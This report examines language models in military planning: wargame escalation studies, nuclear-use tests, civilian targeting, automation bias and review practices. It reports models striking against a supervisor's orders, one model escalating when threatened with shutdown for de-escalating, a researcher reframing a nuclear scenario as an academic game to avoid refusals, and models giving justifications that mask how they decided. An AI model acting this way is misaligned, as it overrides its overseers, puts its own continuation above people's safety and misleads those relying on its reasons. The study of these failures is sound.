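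Plans drafted by language models can lack a real priority. The best account of this error comes from US Forces Japan, where Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner, and his colleagues used the models in real campaign planning. They worked mostly on classified networks with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, through Maven, and tried other companies' models through a service called Ask Sage. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, found that the models were very good at organising material into tidy, defensible plans, but that this was also the problem, because the plans tended to weight every objective evenly and so didn't show what mattered most.

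At the river, such a plan might give equal weight to seizing the bridge, protecting civilians, deceiving the enemy and keeping a strong reserve. All four are reasonable aims, but the brigade can commit most of its artillery to only one of them, and someone has to decide which. Denzel has seen staffs treat a coherent recommendation from a model as an acceptable substitute for that decision.

He argues that better data or tighter prompts cannot fix this. That seems too strong if taken literally, since a model told to put the bridge first will usually write a plan that does. But in that case the person who wrote the prompt set the priority, which is more or less his point. He acknowledges that human staffs also wrote evenly balanced plans to avoid arguments long before they had AI. But such a plan used to take days to write, and somebody might have noticed the missing decision in that time.

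Denzel's team did find a good use for the models. US Forces Japan has to maintain military readiness, manage an alliance, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy, often at the same time. The planners asked the models for frameworks that would define the command's purpose, and each one failed at a different point, usually because it put one role above another. Because new drafts took little effort, the planners could compare these failures instead of defending the one framework they had spent a month on. In the end they advised the commander to accept three separate roles that did not fit a single scheme. Denzel recommends that staffs show a commander several generated drafts and where each one fails.

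His account is one planner's experience, with no comparison group or measurements, and other headquarters may have simpler missions. But it comes from live planning, where planners had to consider what the command should do as well as whether a given plan could work.

### Feasible plans and good plans

A plan is feasible if the force can carry it out with the time, space and resources it has. American planners also expect a plan to be suitable, so that it would accomplish the mission, and acceptable, so that the advantage justifies the losses and risk. COA-GPT's prompt includes all three tests, but the model applies them to its own plans.

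Feasibility is the easiest of the three for software to check, because it involves questions such as whether the brigade has enough boats. The "viable and tactically valid" score in DASH seems to be mostly a test of feasibility, perhaps with some judgement about tactics. A plan can pass as valid and still need more work. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a DASH 3 participant who was sceptical at first, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start.

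Acceptability is harder to judge because it depends on things outside the plan. Suppose the software drafts a brigade crossing that should take the bridge by dawn with few casualties but uses all the division's bridging equipment. If there is another river 30 kilometres further on, the division may have to stop there for a week. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) treats this kind of trade-off as the central difficulty of operational planning: reinforcing one effort may bring local success while another runs out of strength too early, and waiting preserves forces but gives up the initiative. Whether the brigade's plan is acceptable depends on what the division needs next week, and the brigade's software may have no data on that.

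The percentage of options that are workable doesn't measure how useful they are to a commander, who will carry out only one. A staff that offers one excellent plan and two unworkable ones scores 33 percent, while a tool that offers ten workable but mediocre plans scores 100 percent. The staff has done the better job if the commander can tell which plan is excellent.

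## Testing plans in simulations and wargames

A commander with ten workable plans still has to find out which one is good. One way is to simulate each plan on a computer many times against a modelled enemy and record how often it succeeds and with what losses. Division staffs often skip this testing when they have to do it by hand.

### How a simulator scores a plan

*Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (Zhang and Li, 2025) describes the process at China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned defence company. For the river crossing, the process would go roughly like this.

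1. Engineers build a scenario with the natural environment, both sides' equipment and rules for how each unit behaves. One rule might be that enemy tanks drive towards any landing as soon as they learn of it.
2. They change some settings to make versions for comparison, such as Plan A and Plan B. Zhang and Li compared five versions.
3. The simulator plays each version several times, because chance decides whether a particular shell hits. Zhang and Li used ten runs.
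4. The software records how the battle changed over time and calculates measures for each side, such as hit rates.
5. Somebody turns the measures into advice. Zhang and Li gave this job to language models, which took about one to five minutes per report.

Three people and three language models graded the reports, and the people gave the best ones almost 9 out of 10. The grades covered the accuracy of the data analysis, completeness, practicality and layout, but not whether the simulated battle resembled a real one, which would matter most to a brigade deciding where to cross.

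Ten runs is also a small sample. If a plan succeeds with probability $p$, the standard error of the measured success rate after $n$ runs is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a plan that works half the time, this is about 16 percentage points after ten runs, so six wins out of ten are hardly better evidence than five. After 1,000 runs, it is under 2 points. Computer time is cheap, so it is easy to do more runs.

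### One assumption about the enemy

Extra runs do not correct a wrong assumption, because the simulator repeats it every time. Plan B, which sends infantry over the river in boats, leaves them on the far bank for five hours without tanks. Its success therefore depends on how soon the enemy's tanks can reach the landing site. Suppose a simulator plays each plan 1,000 times under two assumptions and finds these invented success rates:

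| Enemy tanks reach the landing site after | Plan A: rush the bridge | Plan B: boats to the north |
|---|---|---|
| Six hours | 55% | 80% |
| Two hours | 45% | 10% |

Plan B is clearly better if the enemy needs six hours, and Plan A is clearly better if it needs two. If the staff is unsure, let $q$ be the probability of six hours. The chances of success are then

$$P_A = 0.45 + 0.10\,q, \qquad P_B = 0.10 + 0.70\,q,$$

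and the plans are equal when $q$ is about 0.58. An intelligence officer who puts $q$ at 70 percent should prefer Plan B, by 59 percent to 52. A colleague who puts it at 50 percent should prefer Plan A, by 50 percent to 45. Two competent officers could easily disagree by that much about a tank company that nobody has seen move.

The simulator can show them that the choice of plan depends on their disagreement, though it cannot settle it. The brigade might then send a drone to look at the tanks and the road, which it would have no reason to do if the screen showed only "Plan B: 59%".

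Some assumptions are harder to check than a driving time. Park and colleagues cite simulations of small units that include leadership, morale and training. All three strongly affect how troops fight, but someone still has to assign a number to an enemy company's morale.

### Why winning at games is different

Computers have beaten the best human players at chess and Go, but a program may not be able to learn war the way it can learn these games. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It had the complete rules, which were the same in training as in a real match. It could start again after every defeat, and each game ended with an undisputed winner.

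A program that plans a river crossing has none of these advantages. The enemy may do something that no programmer put on the list of moves, such as flooding the valley. Nobody can fight the battle 4.9 million times, so the program has to train in a simulator. If simulated boats never get stuck in mud, the program will learn to choose boats too often.

Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, is closer to politics, and in 2022 a program from Meta played it at a human level. But *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that the program's core planning came from an algorithm trained for that game. The board and rules were also still fixed.

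The way a simulation scores outcomes can also be a problem. Rivera and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Emery, who found that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use. A possible reason is that computer models leave out losses that are not material. A simulator that counts ground and tanks but gives no weight to a destroyed city would rate a nuclear weapon as a very efficient form of artillery.

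Simulators are more trustworthy for checking whether a plan is feasible than for ranking plans. If a simulation shows a brigade running out of fuel 10 kilometres short of a river, that result is probably right, but a seven-point difference between two plans' scores deserves much less trust.

### Language models in command of countries

A language model seems to avoid some of these limits. It can play an enemy from a written description and respond to moves that nobody listed in advance, without needing millions of practice games. In the Thunderforge design, AI agents simulate the opposing sides. Whether this is a good idea depends on how language models behave in a conflict. Researchers have mostly studied that behavior by putting the models in charge of simulated countries.

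Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment. In each simulation, one model played all eight invented countries, which had different histories and goals. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade negotiations to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers did not tell the models that the events were simulated.

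The five models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback. Most escalated even when the simulation began without a conflict. They tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Rivera and colleagues found the sudden escalations hard to predict. In a planning tool, that unpredictability might be worse than a steady bias, which staff can learn to correct for.

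In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) say they think the alarm is premature. They repeated part of the experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with less safety training, and made two simple changes. The average escalation score fell by 48 percent at the lowest level of output randomness they tried. When they told the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting, the score fell by 57 percent, and the share of games with nuclear actions fell from roughly six in ten to none.

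Adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 more than halved the score. This is good news for careful users, but it also shows how sensitive the score is to small changes in the prompt. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that the game does not measure whether countries achieve their goals, so a country that gave in to every demand might do very well on their measure. A commander wants to achieve an objective, such as crossing a river, as well as avoid needless escalation.

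Neither experiment compared the models with people. Max Lamparth and colleagues did so in 2024, using a simulated crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, and their responses shifted when the scenario changed. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) adds that the models failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents, which would be a serious fault in software meant to play a particular enemy.

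### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and told only the side whose action it had changed.

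At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases were accidents in which the game's software escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent, even when it was losing badly.

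GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it faced a deadline. Payne's percentages imply that it used nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. It lost all four open-ended games against the other models but won six of the eight games with a deadline. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Still, a brigade that must take a bridge by dawn should be wary of a tool tested only without time pressure.

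When a staff uses a language model to play the enemy, the model's failure to make concessions may matter more than its nuclear strikes. A plan might work mainly by making the enemy's position hopeless, so that its commander withdraws. That plan would score badly against a simulated opponent that never concedes, though a real commander might well withdraw. Payne says AI simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

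*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, describes AI simulations that went differently. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining. Every game in Payne's tournament had a winner, but his rules gave victory to the side ahead on the final balance if neither had won outright.

### Do the models cause the escalation, or the games?

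In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players lead two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute and set their own aims. The researchers expected escalation, but the players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The game escalated to nuclear use only after the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

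League and Dawson suspect that the objective caused the escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead blame the models' training text, which contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. League and Dawson ran each of their three cases only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right. They also let players write their own moves, while Payne's players chose from a list.

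Their explanation would not reassure military planners much, because a mission is an explicit objective. The brigade's orders are to seize a crossing by dawn, not to look for an outcome both sides can accept.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested an extreme case. Nine models advised a country with nuclear weapons on the last move of a game against a country without them. Launching guaranteed victory with no possibility of retaliation. Touchent instructed the models to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent described the scenario as an academic game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use.

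The same version of GPT-5.2 appeared in Payne's tournament, in Touchent's game and in the multiple-choice test by Jensen and colleagues:

| Test | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options in a described crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a country until a fixed end | 8 of 8 appearances |
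| Touchent, in English | Make the final move when launching guarantees victory | 90 of 90 runs |

The rows count different things, since a game offers many chances to use a weapon and a question offers only one. Even so, the results vary too widely to support a claim about GPT-5.2's general willingness to use nuclear weapons. The results arguably mostly reflect how the tests were set up, but armed forces will also give their software objectives, deadlines and instructions, and the table suggests that these can matter as much as the choice of model.

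### The same question, asked again

Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI offer the best evidence on consistency. They gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by experts, varying the country the model advised and some of the wording. They asked each resulting question five times and collected 380,560 responses. In half of the scenarios, the model had to recommend how far to escalate in a crisis.

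Each of the eight models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers to these crises, and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent. On average, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation questions, so a staff that asks once can't tell whether the model would answer differently if asked again. For 24 percent of the questions, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others.

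The models' advice also varied by country. They chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare, so they cannot say whether experts would be more consistent or where the models went wrong. The multiple-choice format also leaves out much of what a real adviser would suggest. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it 19 percent of the time.

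Scale AI sells planning software, which gives it an interest in how people interpret such tests. However, the results are unfavorable to the models, and the researchers published the scenarios and responses for others to check. *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) states the company's view that AI should not make nuclear decisions.

Touchent found that language can also change the advice. When its country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to do all analysis in English raised the rate to 93 percent, while the same instruction with "Japanese" in place of "English" gave 37 percent. Five of the nine models launched nearly every time, regardless of language. American and Japanese officers who plan together might therefore get different advice from the same model on the same problem.

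### Civilian targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured how language models choose targets. This is closer to what a planning tool does than deciding on a nuclear strike, since most headquarters will never plan one but many plan attacks near people's homes. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played countries in 90 simulated crises across three regions. Drinkall counted how often the models attacked civilian objects, which the law of war forbids, and gave each attack a simulated value for civilian casualties.

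All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90, so an armed force's choice of model affects how much legal risk it takes. The average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test of only the opening plan would have missed most of the increase.

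The casualty values can be used to compare models but do not predict deaths in a real operation. Drinkall tested publicly available models and does not claim that military versions would behave the same way. A vendor might, for example, add a rule that blocks attacks on listed hospitals. A buyer could run the same test on the finished product, with the vendor's safeguards switched on, and would learn more from that result than from any of the figures above.

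### Newer models

The models in these studies are old, and nobody would buy a planning tool built on Claude 2 today. Newer models follow instructions much better but still do not reliably avoid the problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models more recent than those Rivera and colleagues tested. The study found similar results, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not remove the risk.

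The Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of their release, which is too soon for most academic studies to test them. Its headquarters may therefore always be using models that no published study has covered. Tests like Jensen and colleagues' help because anyone can rerun the same questions on each new model. Payne's tournament is not known to have been rerun on the models of late 2026.

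The only known test of those models is informal. Fitoussi (2026) ran the experiments in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* partly for fun and published them on his own website. In one, an AI managing a minor naval crisis could protest or escalate, and all five models chose to protest. When Fitoussi added that parliament would permanently shut the AI down if it de-escalated again, Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs, while the other four models almost never did.

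In another experiment, a model led a country whose enemy was about to kill 1,000 of its civilians. The model could prevent this only by destroying a missile battery in a crowded district, which would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States against China, but in none of 12 when it played China against the United States. The samples are small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Opus 5.5, a model from the same family, did not show the pattern, so a buyer could not assume that one model's results would hold for the other.

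Sonnet 5.5 never gave the enemy's nationality as a reason. It justified striking as proportionate because the strike would cause as many deaths as it prevented, but when it refused, it gave the same equal numbers as a reason the strike was hard to justify. An officer who read only one of these answers would find a competent moral argument and no sign that swapping the countries' names would reverse its conclusion.

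## How officers use machine recommendations

An officer who asks a model for advice normally sees one answer and one set of reasons. Whether the officer catches a bad answer depends on what else is on the screen, how much time the officer has, and what happens to officers who reject the model's advice.

### Between the recommendation and the approval

An officer approving a strike on an orchard sees a label, a location and a recommended weapon, but may not see the sites that the software ranked lower or the age and source of each report. The screen also leaves out anything that no sensor recorded. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, points out that the outputs of these systems lack context that people usually need to understand changing human behaviour. For example, the database may list a farmhouse beside the orchard as empty, while a liaison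 officer knows that the family comes back at night to feed the animals.

Asking the software to explain a recommendation may not help an officer judge it. CSET's 2025 report warns that language models can invent justifications that match what the user expects but do not reflect how the model reached its recommendation. Research cited in the report found that such explanations make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

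Some weapon systems attack unless a person vetoes the attack within a set time. Bode argues that a human at the end of such a process can be "ornamental", giving the appearance of control without affecting the decision. Decision-support software waits for an officer's approval with no time limit, but an officer with forty more target nominations to review is under much the same time pressure.

Disagreeing also takes more effort than agreeing. Approval may take one click, while a refusal can mean writing down a reason, calling the intelligence cell and delaying fire. If the battery later shells the crossing, everyone will know who refused the strike. But psychological research finds that people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which should make refusing feel safer. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on what superiors ask for. In Washington Technology's *The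 real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), a former senior military official says that a force works through its prepared target list in about two weeks, and that commanders then start demanding new targets.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and skill loss

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An officer makes an error of commission by approving a strike on wooden guns because the software labelled them a battery, and an error of omission by ignoring muzzle flashes in the drone film because the map shows nothing there.

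The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, or trusting one's own judgement over a program's advice even when there is evidence that the program is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

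A headquarters has to measure both how often officers accept wrong recommendations and how often they reject correct ones, because an officer who rejects every recommendation shows no automation bias but also lets real enemy batteries keep firing.

Officers can lose skills they stop using, but this takes longer to appear. After a year of approving fire plans that software drafted, an artillery officer may no longer be able to write one from scratch, or may take much longer to spot the flaws in a bad one.

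### Experiments with civilians and cadets

The largest experiment on this subject in a military setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested about 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at drawings of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most of these ten, they answered, received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was randomly assigned to be right or wrong.

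People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of switching on AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to a peak of 25 percent as knowledge and experience increased, then fell to 16 percent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. The differences are modest, and switching is not always a mistake. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected an error rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as knowledge and experience of AI increased.

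In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

| Measure | Cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
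| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow bad advice, even after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and attitudes toward it. The adjusted rates are higher than the raw ones mainly because they exclude the rounds where the advice was correct.

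The last row is harder to interpret because it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, although Kahn and colleagues describe filtering for disagreement. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and about 44 percent of all rounds came with AI advice, so there would be about 519 easier rounds with advice before any filtering. Kahn and colleagues report 516. If the row does include rounds with agreement, some of the cadets counted as rejecting correct advice were already right and had nothing to change.

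The advice was also right only about half the time, no better than guessing between two answers, so it made sense to ignore it, even though the researchers had told some people that the AI had undergone "extensive testing and training". Useful software would be right much more often, which might make its errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

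Other features of the test limit how far the results apply to a headquarters. Everyone committed to an answer before seeing the advice, while an officer usually sees the software's answer first. The median cadet finished in 12 minutes, too little time to form a habit. The test could not measure errors of omission. Participants decided from three visible features, which is much easier than reading the signs that distinguish a school from a barracks. The young civilians scored 52 percent during practice, which suggests that many of them were nearly guessing and so had good reason to want help.

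Cadets are a better guide than the public to how officers use machine recommendations, because they are future officers. But they have not yet handled real fire missions under pressure from a superior. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the cadets' results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

### What serving officers say

There is much less evidence on serving officers, and the main study measures their attitudes. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, asking how much they would trust hypothetical AI systems with varying features for strategic decisions. They trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was precise, when people kept some control over it and when there was international oversight.

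These answers do not suggest that officers accept every machine recommendation. An earlier article, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), reported that American service members generally questioned the merits of teaming with AI in a war against a major power. But an officer who gives a sensible answer about trust in a survey may still approve the thirtieth target of the night without opening the file.

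Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) write in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time, even when the recommendations are demonstrably wrong. That is several times the rate among the young civilians and seven to ten times the cadets' rate. Differences in the tasks could explain some of the gap, but applying the figure to officers would require a test on officers.

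### Language models and critical thinking

Research on chatbots is newer. Washington Technology describes a Wharton business school study, published in January 2026, in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper from February found that a popular chatbot's default behavior made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth, much as seeing only evidence for their existing beliefs would.

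A third paper, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, argues that language models make their users' thinking more alike. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who co-wrote it, says this may discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them spot rare exceptions. The similarity could also hide who wrote a report. A commander who knows that one analyst always overestimates enemy strength can correct for it, but not if every report has the same smooth style.

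Washington Technology gives no sample or effect sizes for these studies and does not say whether any tested officers at work. The findings probably apply to a captain drafting a plan on GenAI.mil, since the activity is similar. They apply less clearly to someone checking a yellow box on a map, who isn't having a conversation with the software.

The claim that officers will lose skills rests mostly on reasoning rather than experiments. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that commanders develop judgement by practising it, so a system that takes over the practice weakens the next generation of commanders. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on modernising its forces, has said that people who use AI must stay able to criticise what it shows them. Both points are plausible, but no known published experiment has tested how well staff officers plan without such tools after months of using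 them.

### Twenty seconds or ten minutes

Even an alert officer can only catch errors that the available time allows them to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. The errors fall into four groups:

- 30 are visible on the screen, such as a greenhouse labelled as a battery.
- 40 come to light if the reviewer opens the reports behind the label and checks their dates, which takes three minutes.
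- 20 need a second source, such as a new drone picture or a call to the liaison officer, which takes another five minutes.
- 10 would get past every check available that day.

A reviewer who makes the right check notices the error 80 percent of the time. With 20 seconds per case, the reviewer has time to look only at the screen and catches 0.8 × 30 = 24 errors. With 10 minutes, the reviewer has time for all the checks and catches 0.8 × 90 = 72. The results below assume that reviewers never reject a good target.

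| | 20 seconds | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 24 | 72 |
| Errors approved | 76 | 28 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Reviewers needed in an eight-hour shift | 1 | 21 |

One Israeli officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target from Lavender, though Kahn and colleagues think early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Extra time helps only if it allows another check. If 20 people share a thousand decisions an hour, they have 72 seconds for each one, but in this example they catch no more errors than they would in 20 seconds. Spending ten minutes looking at the same screen doesn't help an officer catch more either.

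Careful review also takes a lot of people. At ten minutes per target, one reviewer can check only 48 targets in an eight-hour shift. A headquarters that trusts its data on where people live might reserve these reviews for targets near homes and accept a quicker look at guns in open fields.

Now suppose better software makes only 20 errors in 1,000, in the same proportions, and the reviewer becomes less alert because errors are so rare. Even if the reviewer notices only 40 percent of the errors the checks could reveal, about 13 wrong targets get through at 10 minutes, fewer than the original 28. But the headquarters now depends more on conditions staying the same. If the enemy brings in a new kind of decoy and the software goes back to 100 errors, the less alert reviewer catches 36 and approves 64.

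### CSET's framework and remedies

CSET's 2025 report advises commanders to examine three things before they use a system: its scope, its data, and how well people understand its output. On scope, the report separates questions that physics can answer, such as where a missile will land, from questions about people. No system can remove the uncertainty about what an enemy will do, just as a thousand coin tosses won't reveal the result of the next one. On data, the report warns that one sensor can flood the system with reports from a single area. An officer at a river might then take a lack of reports from the other bank as a sign that nobody is there.

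The report's recommendations for reducing the risks all concern people and organisations, because CSET expects some faults in the technology to remain.

Commanders should set **criteria for use** for when, where and in what conditions a system may operate, and withdraw it when conditions change. CSET's model for this is the US Navy's Close-in Weapons System, a gun that can fire by itself but may do so only under strict conditions. A brigade might allow target recommendations in open country, but not within 500 metres of a village or from images more than a day old. The evidence that such criteria help is indirect. AI models do fail when the world changes, as models of shopping and traffic did in the 2020 pandemic, but no known trial has measured whether the criteria prevent wrong strikes. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not supply them because, as IAPS notes, it does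 not cover decision-support systems.

CSET also wants limits on scope, especially for chatbots, which can seem able to do anything. A tool that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer may be unsafe for a general who lacks the background to notice what it missed. People do use these tools beyond their intended scope. An Anthropic official told Washington Technology that the company had not validated Claude for compiling target lists. The company also learned only afterwards that the military had used its tools to plan the raid into Venezuela on 3 January 2026.

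The evidence for training is mixed. CSET recommends that people involved in lethal operations pass an examination suited to their role. The cadets' results are encouraging, but their measured background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introductory course could make complete beginners more trusting. Practice at the underlying task may help more. People who identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers on AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

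The remaining recommendations are to certify units regularly, make an officer in each unit responsible for AI, and keep a record of errors and harm. Following them would at least produce the missing evidence. Washington Technology found little sign that the Pentagon monitors how AI affects its users. With few extra resources, a unit could start by mixing known false targets into an exercise and counting how many its officers approve.

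### Showing uncertainty and getting a second analysis

Software could display its reliability to the officer. The cadets used such information well, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in testing. The young civilians changed theirs almost equally often in both cases. But the description covered the adviser as a whole, and an officer needs to know how likely a particular label is to be wrong. Displaying a confidence score for each label can mislead the officer, because a classifier can assign a high score to a wrong label for a decoy.

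Anything added to the screen also takes attention. *Supporting dynamic change detection* reports a simulated naval air-defence task in which some of the 51 participants had an extra tool called CHEX on their display. The two groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they classified threats, but enemy aircraft hit the ship more often when people had CHEX, probably because it gave them one more thing to watch. The increase in hits was fairly large, about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

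Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can also increase misplaced trust, according to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that Kahn and colleagues cite. The review found that the most effective designs make people think critically about an output and check it independently.

That supports asking for an independent second analysis. In the ten-minute example, a second reviewer who works separately and also notices 80 percent of the detectable errors would raise the number caught from 72 to about 86. The gain would be smaller if the second reviewer could see the first one's approval, and both would miss an error in a database they both used. An option that takes less staff time is for one officer to write down a judgement before opening the software's answer, as people did in the aircraft experiments.

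Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose that commanders keep a written account of their reasoning, that staffs assign people to challenge it, and that headquarters maintain a way to work without the software. The last measure would also give officers regular practice in skills they might otherwise lose. The proposals are sensible, but so far no trial supports them.

### How staffs do without software

People made serious targeting errors, such as bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, long before they had AI. The Vincennes disaster might not have happened if the crew had trusted their computer more. CSET acknowledges that software might help people make better decisions under stress, when they tend to look for evidence that confirms a first guess or give bad news too much weight.

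People also defer to other people. In the nine-country experiment, a well-tested human analyst changed the most minds, ahead of an equally well-tested AI. A young captain may accept a confident major's mistake as readily as one made by software.

Even without time pressure, the cadets misidentified 23 percent of the practice aircraft. If a program identified 90 percent of the same drawings correctly, a cadet who always followed it would make fewer than half as many errors as one who never used it, and most of the harm would come from rejecting good advice.

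Lushenko cites research, including Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which found that teams of people and AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. An armed force would therefore learn most by giving the same cases to a staff without software, to the software alone and to a staff using it, then counting the wrong targets each approved and the real ones each missed. No such comparison is publicly known for Maven or its competitors.

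## Whether a machine can exercise command judgement

A trial could show whether a staff or a program approves fewer wrong targets. It would be much harder to show which makes the better commander, because many of a commander's decisions can't be checked against a correct answer. For example, someone has to decide how many soldiers' lives an early river crossing is worth.

Sceptics give several reasons why software cannot take over such decisions. How long each reason is likely to hold depends on where the limit lies, and there are four main possibilities:

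- It may lie in the models of the day. A language model that changes its advice when an officer repeats a question has a fault that a later model might not have.
- It may lie in missing data. Nobody has recorded a thousand crossings of this river against this enemy. A better model can do more with a few cases, but it cannot recover a fact that nobody wrote down.
- It may lie in war itself. The enemy commander may not have decided yet whether to blow up the bridge, so nobody can know. Human commanders face the same limit.
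- It may lie in authority. Someone entitled to set the division's aims has to decide what the crossing is for, and a machine doesn't gain that right by scoring well on tests.

### Prediction and judgement

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) uses economics to argue that armed forces that rely more on AI will depend more on people. It treats machine learning as a way to make statistical predictions more cheaply. According to a Georgia Tech release on the paper, a decision needs data, a prediction drawn from the data, a judgement about how best to act given one's goals and values, and an action. When one of these becomes cheap, people use more of it and need more of whatever goes with it, as cheap cars raise the demand for petrol. Prediction needs good data and clear judgement, which are often lacking in war.

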